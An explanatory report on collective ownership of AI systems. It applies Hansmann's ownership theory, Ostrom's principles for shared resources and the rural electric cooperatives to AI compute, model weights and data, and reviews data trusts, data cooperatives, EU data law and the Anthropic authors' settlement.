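# Cooperative, public and worker ownership of AI models, data and compute

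## What it means to own an AI system collectively

Investors own most of the companies that build the leading AI systems and most of the machines that run those systems. Under collective ownership, a system or part of it belongs to a defined group, which may be its users, the people who work on it, the citizens of one or more countries, or the beneficiaries of a trust. A few such arrangements already exist. Swiss public institutions have trained a language model called Apertus, and archives, universities and other users own READ-COOP, a cooperative that runs an AI service for reading handwritten documents. In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would put shares in AI companies under public ownership. What a group gains depends heavily on whether it owns a model, a service or shares in a company.

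### The parts of an AI system

*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system as a stack of layers. The bottom layer is compute, which consists of specialised chips that carry out many calculations at once and the data centres, networks and electricity they need. The next layer is data, meaning the text, images and recordings that developers use to train a model, and the examples that experts write or label for the later stages of training. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts its data well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and modify it. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. A company or other organisation employs the researchers, signs the contracts and decides what the system may do.

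Using some of these parts leaves less for everyone else. An hour on a chip can go to only one job, which makes chip time what economists call a rival good. Data and weights are non-rival, because a copy costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from the original. Their upkeep is still scarce, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, because somebody has to clean a dataset, document it, host it and defend its licence. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) describes AI models as rival in production and non-rival in inference. That is true of the weights, which a million people can use without wearing them out, but not of the service, since every answer takes chip time that nobody else can use.

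The difference shapes the budget of any collective owner. Training is a fixed cost, while inference costs grow with the number of users. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project about $1.1 billion for the leading training run of 2026. Spread over a million members, that is $1,100 each; over 100 million members it is $11 each. The inference bill per member stays the same in both cases if members use the system equally. For OpenAI, with about a billion users, inference took roughly half of all compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the resources going into AI.)

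The price of a training run also leaves out most of what a developer pays before it. The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a model that supposedly cost $5.6 million. Sieker and colleagues note that this sum covered only the final run, and estimates put the company's whole infrastructure at $1.6 billion.

### Control rights and income rights

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) defines the owners of a firm as the people who have both the right to control it and the right to receive its net earnings. Control rights are the power to decide what a firm or asset is for, usually through votes or board seats. Income rights are the claim on whatever remains after the firm has paid its costs. Most firms put both in the same hands, because people who control a firm but get none of its earnings have little reason to maximise them. Separating the two might be an advantage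 for an AI developer, because a board that gains nothing from a launch has less reason to hurry it.

Shareholders in Alphabet, the parent company of Google, can have a right to dividends without a right to vote. Alphabet pays dividends on all three classes of its stock, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten, and a Class C share none. According to its annual report for 2025, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held about 89.3% of the Class B stock, which gave them about 52.7% of all votes. A public fund could buy Class C shares worth billions and collect dividends every quarter, but those shares would give it no vote on who sits on the board that oversees Google's AI work. Employees who receive Class C stock are in a similar position. The board asked shareholders in June 2026 to approve adding 200 million Class C shares to the employee stock plan, and only Class A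 and Class B holders could vote at that meeting, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

Control of an organization can be separate from the right to its earnings. In a nonprofit, for example, a board has control but nobody has a right to the earnings. So a group that wants a share of the money from AI needs a different arrangement from a group that wants to be able to stop a product. A scheme that promises both has to show where each right comes from.

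Ownership of weights is further complicated by how easy they are to copy. An owner controls them fully only while they stay secret. Once a developer publishes them, creating an open-weight model, anyone can run a copy, subject to any licence the developer attaches. (Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military applications.) People who download a copy gain real independence, but they get no income from the developer and no say over the next version, so publishing the weights does not by itself make a model collectively owned. Garrido-Merchán makes the same distinction between open access and a resource that a community governs by its own rules, which goes back to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared pastures and fisheries.

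### The possible owners

Users can own a system through a cooperative, a firm whose members usually have one vote each, regardless of how much capital they contribute. Members receive the surplus as payments or lower prices. In a worker cooperative, the members are the firm's workers. A state can own a system on behalf of its citizens, either directly through a public agency or at arm's length through a sovereign wealth fund that holds shares in companies. Several states can set up a joint body and divide its costs and votes. In a trust, trustees hold the asset and have a legal duty to a named group, whose members may never vote. Foundations work similarly but serve a stated purpose.

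The table gives one scheme for each pairing of layer and owner where a clear example exists or has existed.

| Layer | Users | Workers | One state | Several states | Trust or foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | – | – | National AI Research Resource | EuroHPC | – |
| Data | MIDATA | Driver's Seat Cooperative | – | – | Common Voice |
| Model weights | – | – | Alia | – | OLMo |
| Inference | READ-COOP | – | – | – | – |
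| Company | – | – | Government Pension Fund Global | – | OpenAI Foundation |

States are mostly involved in the expensive parts of AI, and users and workers where the asset is their own data. Few schemes span data, models and compute. Sieker and colleagues rank AI projects by how public they are, from companies that share open software up to systems that are public throughout. Their example of the top level is Spain's Alia, whose data, model and computing infrastructure are all public. OLMo, which the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes in full, ranks one level lower because it relies on commercial compute. Garrido-Merchán thinks ownership of a single layer is fragile, because power stays just as concentrated when open weights are trained on undisclosed data and run on private machines.

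### How concentrated compute is

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate converts different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 and misses some owners, so the exact share is uncertain. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

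The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. These are middle estimates, and the plausible range for DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million. The five largest developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute.

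A collective does not need to own data centres to reach the frontier, since two of the strongest developers in the world got there by renting them. But renting at that scale takes enormous revenue or very patient investors. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for data centre capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. The spare capacity may not last either. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic will use about 80% of the world's compute within five years if they start from a fifth of it and their use keeps growing a third faster than the total.

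In a dataset that Epoch AI compiled, companies' share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%.

Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at about 75% of global capacity, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. These percentages call for some caution because they describe a sample of known clusters. The sample totals about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, while chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025.

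### The case for collective ownership

Supporters of collective ownership start from this concentration. Sieker and colleagues argue that when a handful of companies decide how AI develops, those companies take the benefits while the public bears the risks. They also report that the three big cloud providers supplied about two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and that by one estimate the start-ups paid up to 80 or 90% of their early funding back to the same providers for computing. Even a successful newcomer therefore tends to enrich the firms it hopes to challenge. A group that owned compute, or shares in the firms that own it, would keep some of that money.

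O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go further and treat the profit motive as a source of danger. They argue that competition for market share gives companies incentives that conflict with safety, and that a technology that might cause a catastrophe should not depend on such incentives. They propose converting the core AI laboratories into nonprofits under collective ownership, and see a strong case for national or international development on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states fund together.

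Frontier models are trained on writing and images made by a large part of humanity, most of whom got nothing for it. *Participatory AI* (2025) concludes that ownership should include a claim on the value that developers derive from a community's data and expertise, as well as a right to take part in decisions. It also accepts that companies may sometimes need to own data to recover the cost of the hardware that generates it. A licence fee or a tax could pay people for their data without giving them a vote, so the fact that the public made the training data supports income rights more firmly than control rights.

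The argument for collective control is democratic. People increasingly depend on AI systems in public services and at work, and *Participatory AI* argues that no proprietary algorithm should shape public life without public oversight. Its preferred model is the public utility, "transparent, regulated, and democratically accountable". A critic can fairly reply that private companies run many utilities under public regulation, so the argument supports good rules but doesn't settle who should own the systems.

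Supporters of collective ownership argue that regulation only sets limits. Within those limits, the owner still decides which languages the system handles well, what to charge and whether to delay a launch, and no regulator can specify all of those choices in advance. A national law also cannot make a foreign company keep supplying its models. Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries which rely on American or Chinese models could face worse terms, degraded service or a complete cut-off.

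### Doubts about capability, safety and release

It is far from clear that collective owners can build AI systems good enough for people to want. In May 2025 the largest known public AI supercomputer, El Capitan in the United States, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. No cooperative or single-country programme operates on that scale. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* favours cooperatives for public compute, but it also regards training compute as the binding constraint and warns that state-backed programmes have tended to come under the control of a few national suppliers.

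Sieker and colleagues argue, however, that concentrated compute need not mean a lasting concentration of ability. They cite DeepSeek's use of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026. But companies trained most of those open models, so the short lag is stronger evidence that a collective owner could adopt and adapt a strong model than that it could train its own.

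Safety is harder to judge, because removing the profit motive leaves other pressures in place. According to Sieker and colleagues, governments have also begun to treat AI as a contest in which one country's gain is another's loss. Members of a user cooperative want a capable, cheap service, and worker-owners depend on the firm for their wages, but a dangerous system may harm people outside the group. O'Neill and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that everyone has a stake in the technology, not just a company's employees. They cite research suggesting that democratic and nonprofit firms meet people's needs better than shareholder-owned ones, but it concerns businesses in general and is weak evidence about how such owners would handle a model that could help someone build a weapon.

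The remaining doubt is about diffusion, the spread of a capability to many actors, including some who would misuse it. Many supporters of public AI (publicly funded systems that are open to the public and accountable to it) consider openness one of its purposes. Sieker and colleagues want at least one fully open model, with its weights, data and code all published, to stay close to the frontier at all times. Yet the most advanced closed models have reportedly crossed the risk thresholds at which their developers must guard the weights closely, and Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to resist publication once open models reach the same level. Since nobody can recall weights after release, a public owner could keep them secret and offer only a service, but it would then have to pay for every user's inference, and outsiders could not inspect the model or run it themselves.

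## Choosing the owner

Investors own most large companies, but farmers own many of the firms that market American crops, and banks came to own the Visa credit card network. Hansmann explained such differences in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) by comparing each group's costs of owning a firm with its costs of dealing with the firm as an outsider. The same comparison can help in choosing an owner for a dataset, a computing cluster or an AI company.

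### Hansmann's test

Hansmann, a professor at Yale Law School, uses the word "patrons" for everyone who sells something to a firm or buys something from it. Patrons include workers, who supply labour, and investors, who supply capital. One group of patrons nearly always owns the firm, and the others deal with it through contracts. In this sense, an ordinary company is a cooperative of the people who supply its capital.

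Contracts leave some patrons exposed. A firm may be the only buyer in the area, or its customers may have spent so much on adapting to it that they cannot afford to leave. Sometimes customers cannot tell what they are buying. American farmers in the early twentieth century could not check the contents of a bag of fertiliser, and investor-owned producers took advantage of this, so farmers set up cooperatives to make their own. Very long contracts add further risks, such as inflation that reduces the value of a life insurance payout. If the exposed patrons own the firm, it has much less reason to exploit them.

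Owning a firm is also costly. Owners have to monitor the managers, absorb losses in bad years and reach decisions together. Hansmann's rule is to choose the group whose ownership makes the total cost for all patrons as low as possible. With n groups of patrons, the total when group j owns the firm is

O(j) + C(1, j) + C(2, j) + … + C(n, j)

Here O(j) is the cost of ownership for group j, and C(i, j) is the cost of contracting with group i when group j is the owner.

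Suppose a grain buyer is the only one in its district. If investors own it, ownership costs $10,000 a year, but farmers distrust its prices and plant less, which wastes another $60,000. If the farmers own it, meetings and amateur supervision cost $25,000 and wary lenders add $15,000. The farmers are the better owners because their total cost is $40,000, compared with $70,000 for investors. If a second buyer opens nearby and the waste under investor ownership falls to $20,000, investors become the better owners, with a total cost of $30,000 compared with the farmers' $40,000.

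Among the costs of ownership, disagreement seems to matter most. When a firm has many owners, they usually want nearly the same thing. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although several would spread the risk, and leading law firms once commonly divided profits among partners strictly by age, apparently to avoid arguments about who deserved more. Poor supervision of managers matters less. When Hansmann restated the theory in 2006, companies controlled by nonprofit foundations made up half the value of Denmark's stock exchange, and they seemed to perform as well as investor-controlled companies. Risk is not decisive either, since families own most American grain farms despite volatile prices and heavy dependence on one crop.

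Hansmann infers these patterns from the kinds of firm that survive in each industry, and concedes that researchers have few rigorous measurements of the costs. The rule also counts only the costs to people who deal with the firm. If a stranger uses an AI model to carry out a cyberattack, the victim has no contract with the developer, so the rule ignores the victim's losses. The lowest-cost owner under the rule may therefore not be a safe one.

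### A dataset, a cluster and a frontier lab

A contract gives people who contribute to a dataset little protection, because they cannot see what a developer does with their recordings or medical records and cannot take back a copy. They can often afford to own the dataset, which needs little capital compared with a data centre. Whether they can run it together depends on how much they have in common. Patients with the same disease might agree on who may use their records, but the millions of people whose writing ended up in training data could hardly make decisions together. Hansmann's solution for patrons who need protection and cannot organise is a nonprofit. Oxfam's donors, for example, cannot check how much food their money bought. A trustee could protect scattered contributors in a similar way.

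A computing cluster is expensive, but its users can share it by the chip-hour, much as a power company's customers share electricity by the kilowatt-hour. While several cloud companies compete for their business, users lose little by renting. They have a stronger reason to own a cluster if they have built their software around one supplier's machines and cannot easily move. Banks that licensed the Visa card from its creator, Bank of America, depended on it in a similar way and feared that it would take advantage of them. Bank of America eventually sold them the network. Twenty universities with similar workloads could own a cluster in the same way, but they would find it much harder to agree on how to share it if they admitted a start-up that wanted every chip for a month.

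A frontier lab needs billions of dollars before a new model earns anything, and a lender cannot easily tell a sensible training run from a reckless one. Hansmann uses this problem to explain investor ownership in general. A firm that borrows nearly all its capital can gamble with it and leave the lenders with the loss, so it is usually cheaper for the people who supply the money to own the firm. Researchers at a lab may be alike enough to govern it together, but few could supply the capital. Hansmann suggests that growing capital needs helped push investment banks from employee ownership to investor ownership. Hansmann describes a democratic state as a consumer cooperative for a territory. It can raise the money through taxes, but its members have very diverse interests.

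On cost alone, investors are the likely owners of a frontier lab while several labs compete. If one lab left its rivals far behind, its users would be like farmers with a single grain buyer, and the case for user or public ownership would grow. Users also cannot tell how carefully a lab tested a model or what it does with their conversations, which favours a nonprofit. But regulation can solve the same problem. Federal disclosure rules helped make fertiliser quality easy to check, and investor-owned firms then won back that market. An opponent of collective ownership can accept Hansmann's whole theory and conclude that governments should regulate the labs instead.

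### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders would ruin any shared pasture, because each herder gets the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. Elinor Ostrom found communities of herders, fishers and farmers that had avoided this outcome for centuries by making and enforcing their own rules. In 1990 she listed eight principles that such communities tend to share. The table applies them to a shared computing cluster and to model weights that the owner has published.

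| Principle | Shared cluster | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Only account holders can run jobs | Anyone can hold a copy |
| Rules that suit local conditions and link use to contribution | Chip-hours can follow contributions | Users can take without giving |
| A say in the rules for those affected | Users can elect an allocation board | Contributors can vote on the next version only |
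| Monitoring that answers to the users | Logs record who used what | Copies run out of sight |
| Penalties that grow with the offence | A smaller quota, then suspension, then expulsion | A lawsuit under the licence, at most |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel can rule on allocations | A panel can bind contributors but not other users |
| Official acceptance of the right to organise | Possible | Possible |
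| Nested layers of organisation in large systems | Campus, national and international centres | Projects within a larger foundation |

Chips suit all eight principles because an operator can meter them and lock people out. Published weights fail the principles on boundaries, contribution, monitoring and penalties. Overuse does not harm weights, but a community that cannot exclude anyone may struggle to pay for the next version. A group that keeps its weights secret and offers only a service can govern its model much like a cluster, because every request runs on chips that it controls or rents.

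Garrido-Merchán applies the principles more widely, to five layers of AI: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation (which includes tests and software tools), and energy. Crossing the layers with the principles gives forty cells, and Garrido-Merchán rates the institutions in each on a four-point scale. Data institutions come out as the most developed, because trusts and cooperatives already have established legal forms. Penalties and the energy layer come out as the weakest areas. For example, hospitals can train a shared model by each training on its own patient records and sending in only the resulting updates, but if one hospital sends corrupted updates, the others can do little except expel it.

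The taxonomy also describes ten recurring types of institution, none of which is strong on every principle. A data cooperative gives its members a vote but has no chips to train with. The National AI Research Resource in the United States monitors its computers well, but administrators decide who may use them. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, is the best example of nested organisation, with national centres under a joint European body, but its users do not govern it. Garrido-Merchán takes these gaps as evidence that ownership of a single layer is fragile. The evidence is thin, since the ratings are the author's own judgement and the examples are recent. BLOOM, an open model that a scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer, dates from 2022, so it offers little evidence about what survives for decades.

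Garrido-Merchán admits that free-riding is a particular danger in AI. Well-funded organisations gain the most from a free benchmark or software library and contribute the least to its maintenance. Licences that require users to give something back might help, but it is unclear how enforceable they would be. The compute bottleneck is harder to escape, because a group that governs its data and models well may still depend on frontier machines that only a few organisations control. Public clusters can relieve the shortage without giving users a vote.

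### The rural electric cooperatives

American farmers solved a shortage of capital in the 1930s through cooperatives and federal loans. In 1935, less than 11% of American farms had electric service, compared with 90% of city residents, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Rural Electrification Administration in Minnesota*. Supporters of collective ownership can point to these farmers as proof that users can own costly infrastructure. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) draws a parallel between AI and the electricity industry of that period.

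Most private utilities doubted they would recover the cost of running lines to scattered farms, as the Richmond Fed explains. The Rural Electrification Administration's *Rural Lines—USA* (1981), the federal agency's own history, reports that farmers usually had to pay $2,000 to $3,000 a mile for a line and then higher rates than people in town. A committee of utilities told the government that rural electrification was "a social rather than an economic problem" and that very few farms that needed power for major operations lacked it. In 1933, Morris Cooke, an electrical engineer, published estimates of line costs that were $300 to $1,500 a mile below the companies' figures.

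President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935, with $100 million to lend, and appointed Cooke to run it. The utilities offered to use all the money themselves. Cooke rejected their plan, and the first four loans went to three cooperatives and a town. Farmers in the Northwest had formed electric cooperatives as early as 1914, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, but federal money allowed them to spread.

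The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 allowed loans of up to 25 years at the government's own borrowing rate and gave preference to cooperatives and public bodies. To get a loan, farmers had to incorporate, elect directors and show that they could repay it. The Rural Electrification Administration was likely to approve a project that signed up three members per mile of line, at $5 each. Members were not personally liable if the cooperative defaulted, according to the Living New Deal's *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)*. In Hansmann's terms, the government took on most of the risk and left farmers to monitor the managers and settle disagreements. Farmers had good reason to take part because they all wanted the same service and most could get it nowhere else.

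Members also kept costs down by giving the cooperatives free rights of way over their land, and many read their own meters. The agency's engineers used stronger wire that needed 18 poles a mile instead of 30. Lines that had cost $1,500 to $2,000 a mile before the programme cost less than $825 by 1939.

The share of farms with electricity rose from 10.9% in 1935 to more than 30% in 1940, 78% in 1949 and almost 99% in 1981. Some of this growth came from private utilities, which began building partly because of the cooperatives' example. Some companies put up "spite lines" overnight to take the best customers in an area where a cooperative was about to start. Kitchens and Fishback (2013), in *Flip the Switch*, studied the early loans and found that the number of farm homes with electricity doubled within five years. The low interest rates were a large subsidy at first, but borrowers repaid nearly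 all the loans, so the final cost to taxpayers was fairly low.

By September 1980 the agency had lent or guaranteed $35.5 billion and written off $44,478, about one dollar in every 800,000. That record makes the programme look safer than it was, because many of the biggest loans had not had time to fail. Guarantees for large power projects made up more than half the total, and the agency had issued the first of them only in 1974.

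Losses came once cooperatives moved from distributing power to generating it on a large scale. Calbom (1998), in *Rural Utilities Service*, told Congress for its audit office that the federal agency that lent to them had written off about $1.5 billion in less than two years. Another 13 generating cooperatives were in financial trouble and owed $10.5 billion, nearly half the debt of all such cooperatives. Many had invested in nuclear or coal plants that ran over budget or served demand that never appeared. One cooperative had a minority share in a nuclear plant that was projected in 1976 to cost $430 million and had cost $3.9 billion by 1987. It paid the government $237 million, and the government forgave the remaining $982 million of its debt. Cooperatives had few reserves because they keep little profit, and state regulators often refused to let them raise their rates.

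The debt of troubled borrowers had fallen to $6.3 billion by September 1998, according to GAO's *RUS' Electric Loan Portfolio*. Much of the fall came from reclassifying four borrowers as financially sound and from writing off part of what others owed.

### Where the electricity precedent breaks down

Building a rural power line in 1935 involved little technical risk. Central power stations had operated since 1882, and by 1915 engineers could transmit power up to 100 miles. A line was also close to a natural monopoly, since a second set of poles to the same farm would rarely pay for itself. Members had no other supplier to switch to, so a cooperative could count on their payments for decades. Because the lines stayed useful for a long time, the government could lend for 25 years and, after 1944, for 35.

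Frontier AI has none of these advantages. Nobody knows before a training run exactly how good the model will be, and users can switch to a rival without waiting for a new line. Chips lose value as faster ones arrive, and models lose value even faster. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a cooperative's expensive model would soon compete with free ones.

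The length of the loan has a large effect on what members pay. Suppose a cooperative with a million members borrows $1.1 billion, the cost that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading training run of 2026. At 3% interest, close to what the early electric cooperatives paid, a 25-year loan costs each member about $63 a year. If the model stays useful for only two years and the loan must be repaid in that time, each member pays about $575 a year. That excludes the cost of inference, and after two years the cooperative has to borrow again.

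A frontier lab is more like the nuclear plants than the power lines, in that it makes a very large bet on a project whose cost and demand are hard to forecast. The generating cooperatives at least had a captive market, because long-term contracts obliged their members to buy nearly all their power from them. Even so, several members went to court to escape those contracts when the power became too expensive. Users of an AI cooperative would have the same motive to leave as soon as a better model came out.

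The precedent is more useful away from the frontier. A cooperative could run an existing open-weight model for people whom companies serve badly, such as speakers of a small language. Like the farmers, it would rely on technology that already works. A public lender could finance its chips on similar terms, but the cooperative would have to repay the loan before the chips became obsolete.

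## Pooling data in trusts and cooperatives

People who want to own data together can pool it in a data trust or a data cooperative. In a trust, a trustee manages people's data, or their legal rights over it, and has a duty to act in their interests. In a cooperative, the members are in charge. Both have more advocates than working examples, and neither gives people much power over data that AI companies have already copied.

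### How a data trust works

According to Lau, Penner and Wong (2020), a 2017 report for the British government recommended data trusts as a way for organisations to share data with AI developers. These arrangements need not be legal trusts, but Delacroix and Lawrence propose one that would be in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). English courts developed trusts in the fourteenth century to help people such as crusaders, who signed their land over to someone while they were away and had no other remedy if that person kept it.

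Suppose 5,000 people with diabetes want university researchers to study their medical records but do not want insurers to see them. They write these wishes into the terms of a trust and appoint an independent trustee. Each patient then hands the trustee their data rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. These include the rights to get a copy of the data, to move some of it to another organisation and to demand its deletion in certain cases. The hospital can keep storing the records, because the trustee needs only the rights.

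When a research group asks for access, the trustee checks the request against the trust's terms. The trustee can refuse or approve it with conditions, such as letting only health professionals see the records. One decision covers all 5,000 patients. If the researchers break the conditions, the trustee can demand that they delete the data. A patient who dislikes the trustee's decisions can move to a trust with different terms.

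The trustee owes the patients undivided loyalty, a stricter duty than taking reasonable care. Trustees may charge a fee, but they may not profit from the data or let their own interests conflict with the patients'. If a patient sues, the trustee has to prove that they acted properly, and a court can enforce the trust's terms. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that a company that collects data cannot also be its trustee, because it has to make money for its shareholders from the same data.

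Lawyers disagree about whether data can go into a trust. A legal report for the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, concluded in 2019 that it cannot, because data is not property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trusts hold rights, such as a bank account, which is only a right to receive payment from the bank.

Their plan has a more practical problem. When they wrote, the GDPR let people ask a nonprofit to bring complaints and lawsuits for them, but it did not let them transfer their rights to copy, move or delete data, so legislators would have to change the law. The rights are also limited. Researchers can refuse to delete data if the loss would seriously damage their study, and an organisation has a month to answer a request for a copy, while an efficient trust would need an answer in milliseconds.

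### How a data cooperative differs

*Data Cooperatives* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2019) proposes a design in which each member collects copies of their own data in a personal store and can add to it, delete from it or suspend access to it. Members agree on the rules and elect the leaders, who have a legal duty to put members first. The beneficiaries of a trust rely on the trustee's duty and the courts, while members of a cooperative can also vote their leaders out. The difference is smaller if a trust's terms require the trustee to consult the beneficiaries.

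A researcher sends an algorithm to the cooperative, which checks that it is safe and asks members for permission. The cooperative then runs it on members' data stores and returns only totals or averages, so outsiders never receive the underlying data. Members must give specific consent to any result about them as individuals. A ride-hailing driver could find out whether other drivers earn more on similar routes without seeing anyone else's records.

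Hardjono and Pentland want the cooperative to learn what members need and use that knowledge to negotiate better services and discounts, rather than sell members' data. Their rules suit statistics better than AI training, because a model can memorise some of the personal records it is trained on, which gives its developer more than an average of those records. To contribute to a model, a cooperative would have to relax the rule on safe answers or train the model itself and keep the weights.

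Hardjono and Pentland suggest that credit unions, the member-owned banks with almost 100 million members in the United States, could host data cooperatives. Several states have asked credit unions to consider it. When Pentland spoke to MIT Sloan, the idea had not yet caught on, and he described credit unions as "conservative".

### What European law provides

The European Union's Data Governance Act (2022) sets rules for organisations that connect people who have data with people who want to use it, including data cooperatives. Such an intermediary may not use the data for its own purposes, except to improve its service. It must run the service through a separate legal entity, and it cannot make its prices depend on whether customers buy its other products. An intermediary between individuals and companies must also act in the individuals' best interest. Intermediaries can start work as soon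 as they have notified a national authority, without waiting for approval.

The Act also creates a register of nonprofit "data altruism" organisations, which collect data that people donate for purposes such as medical research. Donors can recover their costs but cannot earn anything. These rules might make people more willing to trust an intermediary but do not oblige AI companies to negotiate with one.

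The Act may not last, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it and moving a lighter version of its rules into another law. A draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) justifies the change by citing an evaluation that found the rules too strict for intermediaries to become financially sustainable. Under that draft, the rules would become voluntary, and an intermediary could offer other services without setting up a separate legal entity. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the reform as a whole shifts control towards the companies that hold data. Both points have some force, because an intermediary that sells other services can pay its staff more easily but also has a reason to favour its customers over the people whose data it handles.

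The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In the European Parliament, divisions within the largest political group have paused the talks at least once, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

### What happened in the trials

The best-known proposal for a data trust was never carried out. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to build a neighbourhood full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront. Its June 2019 plan included an Urban Data Trust, an independent body that would decide who could collect and share data about the area. Scassa (2020), in *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing*, traces how the plan failed. Critics complained about secrecy, experiments on residents and too little public participation, and local start-ups feared that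 the company's technical standards would shut them out. Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the land, rejected the trust, and Sidewalk Labs abandoned the whole project in May 2020.

The scheme had little in common with the trust that Delacroix and Lawrence describe. The company that wanted the data designed the scheme, residents had not pooled any rights, and a pedestrian who walked past a sensor could not have switched to a different trust. The elected city council did not lead the project from the start. Scassa finds that the public held its own discussion in parallel with the one within the company's plan, and that the public discussion probably influenced the rejection.

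In 2019 the Open Data Institute reported on three pilots, which dealt with food waste, the illegal wildlife trade and city data in the London borough of Greenwich. The pilots mainly explored how organisations could share data with each other. The institute's legal report favoured contracts or companies over legal trusts, so the pilots are weak evidence about whether individuals would hand their rights to a trustee.

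Projects that individuals join have lasted longer. MIDATA started in 2015 as a health data cooperative and helps people set up regional cooperatives that store members' records and let them control access, according to Public Seminar's *Data Cooperatives for Pandemic Times*. Driver's Seat was a driver-owned cooperative that analysed its members' data to help them work more profitably. Open Humans is a nonprofit platform where people upload personal data, such as genetic results, and choose which research projects may use it. None of the three began as a way to bargain with AI developers.

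*Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), by the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute, uses MIDATA, Driver's Seat and Open Humans as its case studies and includes a survey of 45 people who worked on such projects or related topics. The projects carried out many of the functions of a data trust, but they struggled to combine pooled data, group negotiation and independent trustees with a legal duty. The respondents were optimistic about data trusts, but people who already work in the field are likely to be.

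### Why joining is slow and bargaining power is weak

Companies have no reason to negotiate with a new data trust until it has many members, and people have little reason to join until companies negotiate. Many people do not know that devices are collecting data about them. Some large organisations told researchers that they had never been asked for a copy of someone's data, although people had been entitled to request one for more than fifteen years. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that trusts might help only people who already understand the problem. They suggest that governments could enrol everyone in a default trust, as some do with pensions, and let people leave or switch. They admit that this is paternalistic and would need careful safeguards.

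Running costs are another obstacle, because someone has to pay for trustees, secure computers and perhaps insurance, and a trustee cannot cover those costs by exploiting the data. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) lists coordination, growth and member engagement among the main difficulties for cooperatives. Leaving can also be complicated. A smart speaker, for example, records a whole household, and one person's share of the data is hard to separate.

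An AI developer may be able to do without even a large group's data, because a language model's errors fall slowly as its training data grows. Suppose a million people each contributed an equal share of the data, and the part of the error that more data can reduce is proportional to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of data. The table shows what happens if some of them withdraw before training.

| Contributors who withdraw | Rise in reducible error |
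|---|---|
| 1 person | 0.00001% |
| 100,000 people (10%) | 1.1% |
| 500,000 people (50%) | 7.2% |

The exponent is only illustrative and varies between models and kinds of data. But the pattern explains why one person cannot expect much for their data, and why a boycott would need enormous support before a developer noticed.

Developers also hold copies of much of the data they need. A photographer who joins a trust in 2026 can refuse permission for new pictures but cannot withdraw pictures that a developer copied in 2022, unless the law grants a right to have them deleted. Deleting the files does not change a model already trained on them.

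People can also reveal information about others who never joined a trust or cooperative. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who uploads their DNA to a genealogy site and exposes information about relatives, and uses it to argue for making decisions about data collectively. For the same reason, a group cannot fully protect its members while their relatives and neighbours keep sharing data.

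### Dividing $1.5 billion among authors

The largest payment so far went to people who had not formed a trust or cooperative. A group of authors sued Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, for downloading books from two online libraries of allegedly pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

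The fund covers roughly 500,000 works, according to Bricker Graydon's *Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants* (2026). The lawyers first requested 25% of the fund, later reduced their request to 20%, and changed it again in March 2026. At 20%, they would receive $300 million, leaving $1.2 billion. The payment for each book depends on the rule for dividing the money.

| Rule | Payment |
|---|---|
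| Equal amount per work | $2,400 per book |
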